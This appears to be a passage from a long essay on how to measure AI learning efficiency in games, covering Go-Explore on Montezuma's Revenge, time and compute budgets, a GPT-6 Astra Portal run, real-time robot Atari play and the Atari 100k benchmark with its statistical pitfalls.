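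A second version of Go-Explore defines its cells by the explorer's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where it found the keys it is carrying. The developers used their knowledge of the map to write code that works these out from the screen. This version finished the first level after an average of 57.6 million frames and went on to find 238 rooms over about nine levels. Its trained networks averaged 666,474 points. The best game, played without the usual time limit, lasted 28.7 hours and reached 18 million points, compared with a human world record of 1.2 million.

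### Hours of play and permitted help

| Method | Result | Frames | Hours of play | Help allowed | Within 100 hours? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN (2016 baseline) | 0.02 points | 200 million | 926 | none | no |
| Pseudo-count bonus | 15 rooms | 50 million | 231 | none | no |
| Single demonstration | 74,500 points | not reported | unknown | human demonstration, resets, no sticky actions | unknown |
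| Random network distillation | all 24 rooms in one run | 1.6 billion | 7,407 | none | no |
| Go-Explore, exploration phase | 35 rooms on average | 1.2 billion | 5,556 | resets, deterministic play | no |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen features, exploration phase | first level finished | 57.6 million | 267 | resets, deterministic play, features | no |
| Go-Explore, trained network | 43,763 points | 4.35 billion for the second phase | 20,139 | resets, deterministic exploration | no |
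| Go-Explore with hand-chosen features, trained network | 666,474 points | 4.59 billion for the second phase | 21,250 | resets, deterministic exploration, features | no |

None of the methods with a known frame count visited every room of the first level within 100 hours. The pseudo-count agent was still nine rooms short after more than 200 hours. Go-Explore with hand-chosen features needed 267 hours to finish the level, which doesn't require visiting every room.

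Those 267 hours also depend on loading saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues write that loading a saved state, instead of replaying the route to a cell each time, reduced the number of steps they had to simulate by at least a factor of ten. If that ratio holds here, the same search without saved states would take more than 2,600 hours.

Ecoffet and colleagues chose the size of the shrunken image and the number of shades by trying many combinations. The plain frame counts in the table leave out those trials, which a person learning the game doesn't get. The counts for most of the other methods probably leave out similar trials, since researchers usually try several settings before the run they report.

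### The dispute over Go-Explore

Uber's announcement opened with scores of more than 2 million on Montezuma's Revenge, which came from the version with hand-chosen features. Critics objected to comparing these scores with those of programs that had only the raw screen. Stanley and Clune called the added knowledge minimal and easy to obtain, and pointed out that the final network still played from pixels alone. They also reported an average of 35,410 points for the version without that knowledge, about three times the previous best of 11,347.

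That is a good answer to the claim that the features explain the whole result, but they did make a large difference. In the later paper, the features cut the number of frames needed to finish the first level by a factor of 11 and raised the final score by a factor of 15. Go-Explore's developers built in the knowledge that keys and rooms matter, which a newcomer to the game has to discover.

Clune later put more weight on the built-in knowledge. Lu, Hu and Clune write in *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2025) that the original algorithm's success relied largely on carefully hand-designed rules for choosing, exploring and saving states, and that the routes it finds are typically much worse without such knowledge.

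Even the shrunken image may suit Montezuma's Revenge unusually well. On Pitfall, another Atari game with few rewards, the version without features found 22 rooms but scored no points. Ecoffet and colleagues think this is because many places in Pitfall look almost identical but require different actions. The method can run on any Atari game without new code, but it won't necessarily work on all of them.

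The other complaint was that Go-Explore's first phase explored a game with no randomness and jumped back to saved states, whereas Burda and colleagues had trained their agent with the randomness of sticky actions throughout. Some critics described Go-Explore as little more than an exhaustive search of a game its developers had made easier, followed by imitation of what the search found.

Stanley and Clune replied within about a week, distinguishing two kinds of problem. In the first, only the finished agent has to cope with randomness, and any training method that works is acceptable. They gave robots as an example, since engineers mostly train them in simulators, which can be made perfectly repeatable. In the second, the agent has to cope with randomness while it learns, as it would in the real world. Stanley and Clune proposed separate benchmarks for the two and accepted that random network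 distillation held the record on the second.

When the existing networks were tested with sticky actions, their average score fell from 35,410 to 19,540 without features and from 469,209 to 72,543 with them. Networks retrained with sticky actions averaged 33,836 and 281,264, respectively, and in January 2019 the paper reported the higher figures in the table. The finished networks could therefore handle randomness, though the exploration phase still took place without it.

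Go-Explore's success is hard to attribute to exhaustive search alone. Ecoffet and colleagues note that standard planning methods, which may also try out moves in the emulator, score zero on Montezuma's Revenge because there are far too many possible situations to search. Go-Explore succeeded by grouping similar screens into "cells" and returning to those at the edge of what it had already explored. Ecoffet and colleagues believed that a trained network could return the program to a cell instead, which would remove the need for saved states but require much more computation.

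The distinction between the two kinds of problem seems right to me for engineering. If a company needs a robot that works, it has no reason to care whether the training was realistic. But a test of general learning is about the training itself, and the Montezuma criterion compares an AI system with a person who has only the standard controls. The second kind of problem is therefore the relevant one for such a test, and Go-Explore's results from 2018 and 2019 don't address it.

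### Forecasts of the record without domain knowledge

The same dispute affected forecasts. The later Metaculus question on the record score resolved at 43,791 points, against a median forecast of 1.08 million. The score differs by only 28 points from the average that Ecoffet and colleagues reported in January 2019 for Go-Explore without features. The 2023 record was therefore probably a Go-Explore result, and hardly anyone had improved on it under those rules in four years.

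Forecasters had expected the record to rise. For the version of the Metaculus question that covered January 2022, the lower quartile of the forecast was 46,770, so the 42 forecasters together gave a more than 75% chance to a score above the actual record.

The median forecast of 1.08 million would have been far too low if the questions had allowed hand-chosen features. When forecasting opened in February 2021, Go-Explore's best game had already reached 18 million, twelve times the highest score on the question's scale. Some forecasters may have been thinking of those better-known scores and overlooked the rule against hand-chosen features, although nothing in the forecasts confirms this.

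### Exploration and learning

Later work has built on both of the main ideas from 2018. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies Burda and colleagues' bonus by having the second network predict numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which is meant to make the bonus more consistent. Lu and colleagues keep Go-Explore's archive but use GPT-4 to choose which state to return to, what to try there, and which discoveries to save.

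Lu and colleagues tested their program on arithmetic puzzles, a grid world and text adventures. The arithmetic puzzles involve making 24 from four given numbers. The program solved all 100 test puzzles within 150 operations each, and reached 100% success about 70% faster than the next-best method, a systematic search. It still returns to earlier states by loading them, though the researchers say a language model could instead follow a record of the earlier route. The program uses knowledge from pretraining to judge what is interesting, so a budget that counts only actions in the task leaves out most of the experience it draws on.

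The older methods carried over unevenly to other Atari games that are hard to explore. Random network distillation beat the average human on Gravitar and Venture, but it scored −3 on Pitfall, where the human average is 6,464. OpenAI couldn't find settings that got its demonstration method through the full training on Gravitar or Pitfall. Even a strong result on Montezuma's Revenge was therefore a poor guide to performance on similar games.

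Montezuma's Revenge was hard for all these programs mainly because the rewards were hard to find. OpenAI separated exploration from learning by giving its agent a demonstration, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then learned to score 74,500. OpenAI concluded that exploration was the harder problem in this game. Go-Explore's first phase explored almost without learning. It chose its actions at random and stored places and routes without training any network, and it still visited more rooms than a whole level contains.

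If the rules let an agent return to saved states, the number of rooms it reaches may be a poor measure of learning. An agent that starts with random weights and has only the screen and the standard controls must find the rewards by playing, and agents that succeeded this way needed far more than 100 hours of play. A pretrained model might need much less because it has already learned that keys open doors.

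## What a time budget counts

The frame counts for Go-Explore and the programs before it measure how long the game ran. They leave out how long the computers took to choose each action, how often the programs trained on old frames, and how much the hardware cost. A test could limit any of these instead. The choice affects the budget premise, which requires the limit to count the experience that matters.

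A budget in frames or hours of game time limits how much of the game an agent sees, but not how long it computes between frames or how many times it reuses stored frames. A budget in clock time limits both, but an agent can get around it by playing many copies of the game at once or by running the game faster than the console did. A budget in actions limits how many times the agent can act, but not how much it computes before each action. A budget in computation or money limits how much the agent computes, but an agent with a small, cheap neural network could play for years without reaching the limit.

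### The Portal run in five units

GPT-6 Astra's run of Portal in September 2026 seems much longer or shorter depending on the unit used to measure it. In Portal, the player uses a gun that opens two connected holes in walls, floors or ceilings to cross a series of rooms. *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026) summarises the notes that CozyBlaze published with the software. CozyBlaze told Astra to complete the game, gave it no hints and turned off web search. Astra began at 5 p.m. San Francisco time on 4 September and reached the closing credits 23 hours and 43 minutes later.

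| Unit | Portal run | What the unit leaves free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game time | about 2 hours | thinking, training on old experience |
| Clock time | 23 hours 43 minutes | parallel copies, faster play |
| Actions | 3,336 tool calls | thinking, the length of each call |
| Computation | 434.8 million tokens | experience |
| Money | $571.18 at API prices | experience |

A tool call is a request from the model to outside software. Tokens are the small pieces of text or image that a model reads and writes. API prices are what OpenAI charges developers for each use. Under a ten-hour limit, this run would pass if the test counted game time but fail if it counted clock time.

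The two hours come from the edited video that Tom's Hardware describes, so the actual play time may differ somewhat. The clock time includes an interruption when the service ran short of capacity, and Astra ran in a faster mode afterwards. The same model making the same choices could have finished earlier or later on another day.

The number of calls only weakly limits the amount of play. One call can contain a plan of up to 1,000 steps, covering about 99 seconds of the game. The 3,336 calls averaged about two seconds each, but they would have covered almost 92 hours in total if every plan had been the maximum length.

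More than 426.4 million of the run's tokens were cached input, which the model had already processed and could reuse at a lower price. The other tokens made up about 2% of the total, so the run would fit within a limit of 10 million tokens only if cached input didn't count. A $200-a-month subscription covered the run, so CozyBlaze didn't pay the $571.

Astra received the character's coordinates and the direction of the camera, which a person has to judge from the picture, and none of the five units accounts for that help. A new player spends part of the first hours learning to make those judgments. The totals also leave out anything Astra had learned in training about Portal, which came out in 2007. CozyBlaze published the controller, the settings and cleaned logs of the session, so others can check the counts and try the same run without the coordinates.

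### Pauses in reflex games and puzzle games

Astra's pauses averaged about 23 seconds per call, including the interruption. At the usual Atari rate of 15 decisions a second, a player would have made about 350 decisions in that time if the game had kept running.

If Pong pauses whenever the agent wants to think, the agent no longer needs quick reactions and only has to predict where the ball will be. A person who stopped to think during a normal game would miss the ball. In a sliding-block puzzle, pausing would make no difference, because nothing moves until the player moves it. A person can also stop to think there and lose only time on the clock.

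Portal lies somewhere in between, because a player can study most rooms for as long as necessary, but some jumps depend on falling speed and on firing the gun at the right moment. Pausing probably gave Astra little help in working out what to do and more help in doing it. But Astra had to write each plan in advance and saw the result only after the plan had run, so it couldn't correct a bad jump in the air as a person can. Pausing is a greater advantage in Montezuma's Revenge, which is a reason to treat Krug's video of Astra with more caution than the Portal run.

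A strict real-time rule would keep the game running while the agent decides what to do. It would test whether the agent can learn the game, choose actions quickly enough, and tell when it has time to think. An agent that learns from very little experience could still fail because its hardware is slow. Real-time play is useful to measure, but it makes the results of a learning test hard to interpret unless the testers also report how the agent performs when the game pauses for it to think.

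### Learning on a real joystick

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup, built at Keen Technologies, in which the game doesn't wait for the agent. A small device runs an Atari game on a screen at the normal 60 frames a second. A camera films the screen, and a robot with three motors moves an ordinary Atari joystick. The agent also receives the reward through the camera, as a pattern of square markers next to the game.

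The equipment takes about 165 milliseconds to move the joystick after something appears on the screen, which is close to a typical human reaction time. That figure excludes the time a neural network needs to choose an action. To keep the rest of the delay short, the agent sends each action as soon as it chooses it and learns in the gap before the next observation.

This arrangement limits how much the agent can rehearse, and a frame budget doesn't. The agent trains once every four camera frames, on 16 stored moments, so each moment is used about four times on average. In an emulator that waits while the agent trains, the developers could raise that number to forty or four hundred without using more frames. On the robot, extra training would have to fit into the same seconds as the play.

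The agent learned six games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo) in five and a half hours each. Javed and colleagues ran each game four or five times, for a total of about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene.

These results show that an agent can learn from a few hours of real-time play without earlier training. Javed and colleagues report average reward over time instead of final game scores, so the results don't show how good the agent became by human standards. Rewards are also much easier to get in all six games than in Montezuma's Revenge, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a similar agent could explore 24 rooms in 100 hours.

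In a second experiment, agents that had learned for six hours on one robot did worse on all six games when they played on another robot of the same design. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The researchers let the agents keep learning on the new robot in two games, and their play improved. A score in a game of timing therefore depends partly on the equipment, and an hour of practice with one delay isn't quite equivalent to an hour with another.

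### Choosing how long to think

A slow agent in a game that keeps running has to decide when thinking is worth the delay. Earlier studies usually fixed the delay in advance. In 2019, for example, Ramstedt and Pal gave the agent exactly one time step to compute each action. In *Finding the Time to Think*, a June 2026 preprint, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues let the agent choose the delay.

The agents search through possible continuations of the game, and a longer search gives better moves. At each decision, a small separate network chooses how long to search, from one to four frames, with 32 simulated continuations per frame. A fast network, which takes about two milliseconds to run, supplies the moves until the search finishes. The search accounts for these temporary moves, so it plans for the situation the agent will be in when the search ends.

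| Game | Best score with a fixed thinking time | Score with a chosen thinking time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |

The best fixed thinking time was three frames in Pac-Man and Tetris but one in Snake. When the agent could choose how long to think, it reacted immediately in Pac-Man if a ghost was close and searched longest when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris it moved quickly on nearly empty boards and thought longer on crowded ones. The value of thinking longer therefore depends on the situation as well as the game, and an agent that can always stop the game never has to learn when thinking longer is worthwhile.

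Muppidi and colleagues also tested their agent on the board games Hex and Go, under a rule like the one in speed chess. The board stays as it is while the agent thinks, but its clock runs down. The agent nearly always chose the shortest search when it had little time left, and used longer ones much more often when it had more. In Hex it had an expected score of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for the best fixed search. A video game test could use the same rule by pausing the game and counting the thinking time on a separate clock. Slow models could then play games that need good timing, but their total thinking time would still be limited.

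The researchers then ran the game on one graphics processor and the search on another, so that the two ran at the same time. At nine frames a second, the scores stayed close to those in simulation. But with the same trained agent, the slowest of the three types of processor could not keep up at the highest frame rates. The choice of chip could therefore decide whether a system passes under a strict real-time rule.

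These experiments test how well agents use their time. They don't show how quickly a newcomer can learn a game, because the agents had trained beforehand and their search used an exact simulator of each game, which a player of an unfamiliar game doesn't have.

Large models may be too slow even when a few frames of delay are allowed. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, describes two remedies. One is to stagger several calculations so that actions come out at a steady rate. If a model needs a second for each action, 15 staggered calculations can deliver 15 actions a second, though each responds to a screen that is already a second old. That may be good enough for steering along a corridor but not for jumping over a skull. The other remedy, which works together with the first, is to build shortcuts into the network so that a new observation affects the action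 sooner.

### Copies and saved states

Burda and colleagues' largest experiment on Montezuma's Revenge ran 1,024 copies of the game at once. In a test limited to 100 hours on the clock, that many copies running at normal speed could produce 102,400 hours of play, or nearly twelve years, whereas one person could play for at most 100 hours.

The obvious correction is to add up the game time of all the copies, which gives each of the 1,024 just under six minutes. The total now matches the person's, but a person starts the second hour with everything learned in the first, while copies that play simultaneously can all make the same beginner's mistake before any of them has learned from it. Parallel play is then more of a handicap than a way around the limit, so developers who want to make the most of 100 hours would probably use few copies.

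Saved states are harder to correct for. Suppose a difficult jump comes five minutes into a level, takes five seconds to attempt, and needs 100 attempts to learn. An agent that can reload the game just before the jump needs 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. A player who has to restart the level each time needs about eight and a half hours, even if they never fail on the way to the jump. Go-Explore's savings from resets are large for the same reason.

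Testers could account for resets by adding the time needed to play back to the saved state each time the agent loads it. The two players in the example would then use the same amount of the budget. The agent would still have the advantage of always arriving safely, whereas a person may die several times before reaching the jump again. Where the game itself lets people save and reload, as Portal does, a program can fairly do the same if the human players in the comparison could too.

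### Whether thinking should count

The best argument for counting only experience is that experience is often the scarcest resource. Computation can be spread over more machines and tends to get cheaper, but an hour of experience with a robot always takes an hour and adds wear to the robot. Javed and colleagues had to replace plastic gears with metal ones, and their first version moved so roughly that it also wore out the joysticks. A system that learns from little experience would be valuable in such settings even if it needed a lot of computation.

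Counting only experience also fits Chollet's formula, which has no term for computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a similar reason for counting actions: cost measures the computing resources a system used, while actions measure how much experience of the environment it needed.

One argument for counting thinking time as well as playing time is that a person who plays for 100 hours has to do most of the thinking during those hours, while a machine can compute for any length of time while the game is paused. This objection is fair but weaker than it looks, because people also think about a game between sessions and sleep on it, and nobody counts that time as play. A strict comparison would have to count time outside play for both people and machines.

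A stronger argument is that thinking can be a form of practice. Muppidi and colleagues' search tries 32 continuations in an exact simulator for every frame of the real game, and a frame budget would count only the one real frame. If an agent has built its simulator from what it saw in its counted play, this seems legitimate, because the simulated games add no new information about the real one and the agent is only making better use of experience already counted. If the developers supply the simulator, the agent can discover the game's rules in it without using any of its budget, and the budget no longer measures how much experience the agent needed.

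In practical work, time and money matter regardless of what they are spent on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports both a score and a time for OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks done on a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at a simulated time of about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The scores alone would not show that Astra also took about half the time.

A test of general learning should probably limit the agent's experience of the game, and developers should also report how much computation the agent used. If the test limited computation instead, the result would depend on the speed and price of chips that year. But without a figure for computation, nobody could distinguish an agent that understood the game after two hours of play from one that ran an enormous search on the same two hours of experience.

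### What a budget has to specify

The rules also have to cover what an agent remembers between attempts. Suppose an agent spends 100 hours playing fifty two-hour games and forgets everything after each one. If it has a 5% chance of success in each game, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, so it would very likely pass without getting any better. A language model can avoid starting over each time by keeping notes or a record of earlier games, and a reinforcement-learning agent keeps what it has learned in its network.

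The Montezuma criterion specifies 100 hours of "real-time play" and leaves most of this open. A version that different observers could apply in the same way might have these rules:

- The unit is game time, with a limit of 21.6 million frames that starts at the system's first contact with the game.
- The game may pause between decisions, and the developers report the total time on the clock.
- The system may restart the game but not load saved states.
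- It may play several copies, and the frames of all copies count toward the limit.
- It may keep notes and changes to its network from one attempt to the next. Every attempt counts, including failures, and the system has to succeed repeatedly at the end.
- Computation is unlimited, but the developers report how much they used, and any simulator of the game has to come from the counted frames.

The rule on pauses is the most debatable one for this game. Testers could run the system a second time without pauses. If it succeeded only with pauses, they would know that it had learned its way through the pyramid but couldn't yet act on that knowledge at the game's speed.

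## Sample efficiency on the Atari benchmark

Montezuma's Revenge is part of the Atari benchmark, a set of Atari 2600 games, usually 57, on which researchers compare learning programs. Good results on many games are better evidence of general learning than a good result on one. Atari 100k, which allows about two hours of play on each of 26 games, is the closest test in routine research to learning a new game within a time budget.

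### The games and what the agent receives

Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that nobody had picked to suit a particular program. They started with the 381 Atari 2600 games listed on Wikipedia in July 2012. Of these, 123 had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. The researchers drew 50 of them at random as test games and used five others (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) for development. Other researchers later settled on a set of 57, which added two games to these 55. Katja Grace of AI Impacts didn't know where the two additions came from, but she thought the selection rules shouldn't have made the games especially easy.

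Ideally, researchers would run a finished program on the test games only once and change nothing afterwards, because good results on the games used for development may not carry over to others. For example, one of Bellemare and colleagues' methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five development games and far worse on the others.

Most programs simplify the game before the agent starts learning. Machado and colleagues describe the usual steps. The software merges successive frames, because the console draws some objects only on every other frame, and gives the agent several recent frames at once so that the input shows which way a ball is moving. DQN also reduces every reward to −1, 0 or 1. That makes it easier to use the same settings for all games, but the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1,000 points from one of 10, although researchers judge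 it by the full score.

Researchers normally train a new agent for each game, starting from random weights but using the same learning program and settings. Each agent can play only one game, so a good average on the benchmark shows that the learning program works on many games, not that a single agent can play them all. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a program called STORM needs almost two gigabytes of storage to cover 26 games this way, or about 76 megabytes per game.

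### The human-normalised score

A point in Boxing is worth much more than a point in Alien, so researchers rescale the scores before averaging them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula as a percentage. Without the factor of 100 it is:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

The normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the reference human. In Alien, random play scores 227.8 points and the human 7,127.7, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The program DreamerV3 scores 1,118 after two hours of play, according to *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a rival program. Its normalised score is therefore (1,118 − 227.8) ÷ (7,127.7 − 227.8), or 0.13.

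In Boxing, random play scores 0.1, the human 12.1 and DreamerV3 82, which gives DreamerV3 a normalised score of 6.8. The mean of its normalised scores in Boxing and Alien is about 3.5, which is far from both. Boxing alone adds 0.26 to an average over 26 games, twice DreamerV3's normalised score in Alien.

The human reference scores come from the professional tester who practised each game for about two hours. According to a description quoted by AI Impacts, the tester used the same emulator as the agents, with the sound off, and couldn't pause, save or reload. The scores are averages over around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. That allowed up to about 100 minutes of further play, during which the tester may still have been improving.

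Agents often have longer time limits than human players. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an episode can last 30 minutes. If the human scores come from five-minute games, an agent that survives the full episode has six times as long to collect points.

The result also depends heavily on which human the agent is compared with. Bellemare and colleagues reported scores for a beginner who had never played Atari games. The beginner averaged 620 points in Asterix and 156 in Seaquest, compared with 8,503 and 42,055 for the tester. DreamerV3's score of 1,062 in Asterix is 0.10 on a scale where the tester's score is 1, but about 2.1 if the beginner's score is 1. The comparison is rough because the two people didn't play under identical conditions. Still, an agent could pass the AI Impacts milestone about novices in a game where it scores far below the tester.

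### Reaching the human reference with more and more play

DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, about 460 times the tester's two hours of practice. Later programs averaged well above 1 but still failed at a few games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best earlier programs had beaten the human reference on 51 and 52 of the 57 games and often learned nothing on the rest. In Skiing, for example, the agent gets its reward only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so it has to work out which of many earlier moves caused a bad result.

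Agent57 was the first program to pass the human reference score on all 57 games. It learns 32 styles of play at once, ranging from very exploratory ones to ones that only pursue points, and a controller chooses a style for each episode based on how well each has been scoring. The exploratory styles receive bonuses for reaching unfamiliar screens, calculated partly with random network distillation. Some styles also give much more weight to distant rewards, which helps in games like Skiing.

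The DeepMind paper *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to pass the human reference score on every game. A person had reached the reference level after an afternoon of practice.

MEME also beats the human tester's score in every game, but with only 390 million frames, or about 1,800 hours of play. It trains all 32 of its playing styles on each stretch of play, whereas Agent57 trained only the style that had produced it. MEME also spreads new information through its estimates faster, with a safeguard against sudden large changes. It needed 9 times fewer frames than Agent57 in Road Runner and 721 times fewer in Skiing, with a median of 35 times fewer. But 1,800 hours is still 18 times the limit in the Montezuma criterion, which requires exploring all 24 rooms, and that is harder than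 beating the tester's score in the game.

Kapturowski and colleagues measured how much experience an agent needed to reach a set level of play, whereas Atari 100k measures how well an agent plays after a set amount of experience.

### Learning inside a model of the game

Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k in 2020 along with a program called SimPLe, which gets more out of the limited play by learning to imitate the game. DreamerV3 and many later programs also use such an imitation, called a world model, and go through roughly these steps:

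1. Play the real game for a while and store the screens, actions and rewards.
2. Train a network to predict the next screen and reward from the recent screens and the chosen action.
3. Let the agent practise in the network's predictions, where play costs nothing.
4. Return to the real game with the improved agent, which reaches new situations, and repeat.

SimPLe predicts the game's screens, while DreamerV3 predicts a compressed description of them. Both learn their models of the game only from play that counts toward the budget, so the quality of each model depends on what the agent has seen. If the agent has never reached the second screen of a game, the model has no data on that screen, and the agent may learn to rely on wrong predictions about it.

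EfficientZero, the program from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, also learns a model but uses it to plan. To choose each action, it tries out sequences of actions in the model, spending more time on the promising ones. It was the first program to reach human-level scores on Atari 100k.

### Larger networks and repeated updates

BBF, the program introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar level without a model of the game to practise or plan in. It is a descendant of DQN with a much larger network, which it trains 32 times as often on the same stored play. DQN updates its network once every four decisions, while BBF makes eight updates per decision.

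Repeated training on so little data makes the network fit the first few minutes of play so closely that it has trouble learning from later play. BBF therefore resets its network every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play at this rate. It re-randomizes the last layers and moves the earlier ones halfway toward random values. The agent keeps its stored play, so it can quickly relearn what it knew, this time from a larger and more varied collection.

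After each reset, BBF also changes how it estimates future rewards. At first, its estimates use the rewards from the next ten decisions, and this number gradually falls to three. Using more decisions speeds up learning but makes the estimates less accurate. Over the same period, BBF gives more weight to distant rewards. A reward 100 decisions away, or about seven seconds, counts for 5% of its value just after a reset and 74% later.

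The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning* ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the more frequent updates and the resets. But the larger network is only useful in combination with the others. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, its performance collapsed.

BBF and EfficientZero reuse their experience about equally. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per decision, but each update uses eight times as many stored moments as one of BBF's. Both programs also train the network to predict its own internal description of upcoming screens, which gives it something to learn even when there is no reward. BBF performed much worse when its developers removed this prediction task.

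### Scores and computation

The table includes both means over all games and interquartile means (IQMs). An IQM is the average of the middle half of the scores from runs pooled across all games, so a game like Boxing can't dominate it. Means and IQMs can't be compared with each other.

| Program | Method | Score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientZero (2021) | planning with a learned model | at least 1 | IQM |
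| BBF (2023), 8 updates per decision | large network, resets | above 1 | IQM |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | practice in a learned model | 1.25 | mean |
| STORM, rerun in 2026 | practice in a learned model | 1.14 | mean |
| Mixture-of-World Models (2026) | one model for all 26 games | 1.10 | mean |
| NASDAQ (2026) | DQN-style learning that also predicts the game | 0.93 | mean |
| BBF, 2 updates per decision, rerun in 2026 | large network, resets | 0.84 | IQM |
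| MeanQ-BBF (2026), 2 updates per decision | five BBF networks | 0.96 | IQM |

The last two rows come from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026). An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value will often pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. MeanQ-BBF trains five networks and averages their estimates, so some of these errors cancel out. It uses about eight times as much computation as BBF. A single network of about the same total size used 14 times as much and scored only 0.72.

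BBF at full strength takes ten hours on half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours on four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores, and that IRIS, another program with a world model, takes a week on half an A100. All three agents therefore need far more time for computing than for playing.

The newest programs don't score clearly higher than those from 2021 to 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still calls EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor to EfficientZero, the state of the art. The paper's own program roughly matches two earlier world models but trains more efficiently. Feigenbaum and colleagues used two updates per decision because they lacked the resources for eight, and they expect their program to score higher with more updates.

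In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues thought the benchmark was still worth using even though programs had passed a score of 1, partly because no program had reached the human level on all 26 games in two hours. They proposed the harder goal of matching in two hours what the program Rainbow achieves with the full 200 million frames. Other researchers have kept the large budget. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* uses 200 million frames of training per game.

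### Games outside the 26

Feigenbaum and colleagues say the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. Montezuma's Revenge isn't among them. Kapturowski and colleagues think the small budget encourages researchers to choose easier games, and doubt that some harder games can be learned from scratch in so little play.

The 26 games do include Private Eye, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list with Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall as hard to explore. But an IQM can conceal failure on such games because it leaves out the lowest quarter of scores. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, so about 32 are dropped from the bottom. An agent that learned nothing in six of the games would have all 30 of its scores on them dropped, and could still have an IQM above 1.

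Schwarzer and colleagues also ran BBF on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark's 26. They found these games considerably harder for both BBF and DQN, but on both sets BBF did about as well with two hours of play as DQN did with 500 times as much. This is probably the best evidence that Atari 100k measures more than skill at 26 particular games.

### Tuning on the test games

Even when an agent starts from random weights, its developers have already chosen settings such as the size of the network and the time between resets by trying them out, usually on the same games they later report results on. Machado and colleagues found that some researchers had tuned their settings on the whole collection of games, and some had even tuned them separately for each game.

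Tuning an agent's design can take far more play than the budget allows the agent. Schwarzer and colleagues measured how much each part of BBF contributes by removing one part at a time and training the reduced program 15 times on each of the 26 games. Each variant took 390 runs, or about 720 hours of play. In Chollet's terms, this tuning adds to the agent's priors, and a budget on play does not include it.

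Tuning on the 26 games doesn't necessarily explain BBF's scores. A few dozen settings can't encode a strategy for Alien, so the agent still has to learn what the aliens do. Most of BBF's design choices also helped even more on the other 29 games than on the 26, which is evidence that its developers didn't fit it too closely to the 26. But all 55 are Atari games with the same joystick and similar screens, so the results don't show how well BBF's settings would suit a game from another console.

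### Rankings from a few runs

Two runs of the same program on the same game can produce very different scores, depending on what it happens to discover early. In the NASDAQ results for Freeway, a program called MR.Q averages 19 points over five runs, with a confidence interval from 6 to 31. The human tester scored 29.6, so the interval ranges from poor play to slightly better than the human score.

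Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how much variation between runs affects comparisons of programs. Most papers on Atari 100k had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known programs 100 times on each of the 26 games, then drew small samples from these runs, treating each sample as the results of a separate paper. The median score, which most researchers used at the time, varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, the median scores from two sets of runs of the same program could differ by 20%.

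Some published rankings were probably wrong. A program called DER seems to be better than one called OTR, although OTR had higher published scores. DER had also appeared worse than CURL, whose developers used a protocol similar to reporting the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER that way, it scored far above CURL's published results.

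They recommended the IQM with confidence intervals because it varies less than the median and, unlike the mean, isn't dominated by a few very high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) follows this advice for the same reasons, and so do Feigenbaum and colleagues. Small differences remain hard to interpret, though. MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on 15 of the 26 games, but a fair coin tossed 26 times lands heads at least 15 times about 28% of the time. MeanQ-BBF's higher IQM is somewhat better evidence, but it comes from only five runs per game.

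### Memorised sequences

Most Atari games have no randomness, so an agent can get a high score by repeating one good sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues tested a program called the Brute that relies almost entirely on this method. It records the sequences it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally inserts a random action in case that leads to a higher score.

After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, about twice DQN's 3,501. With sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, the Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. In Space Invaders, sticky actions reduced the Brute's score from 1,432 to 148 but hardly changed DQN's. A high score in a game without randomness therefore doesn't establish that the agent has learned to respond to what is on the screen.

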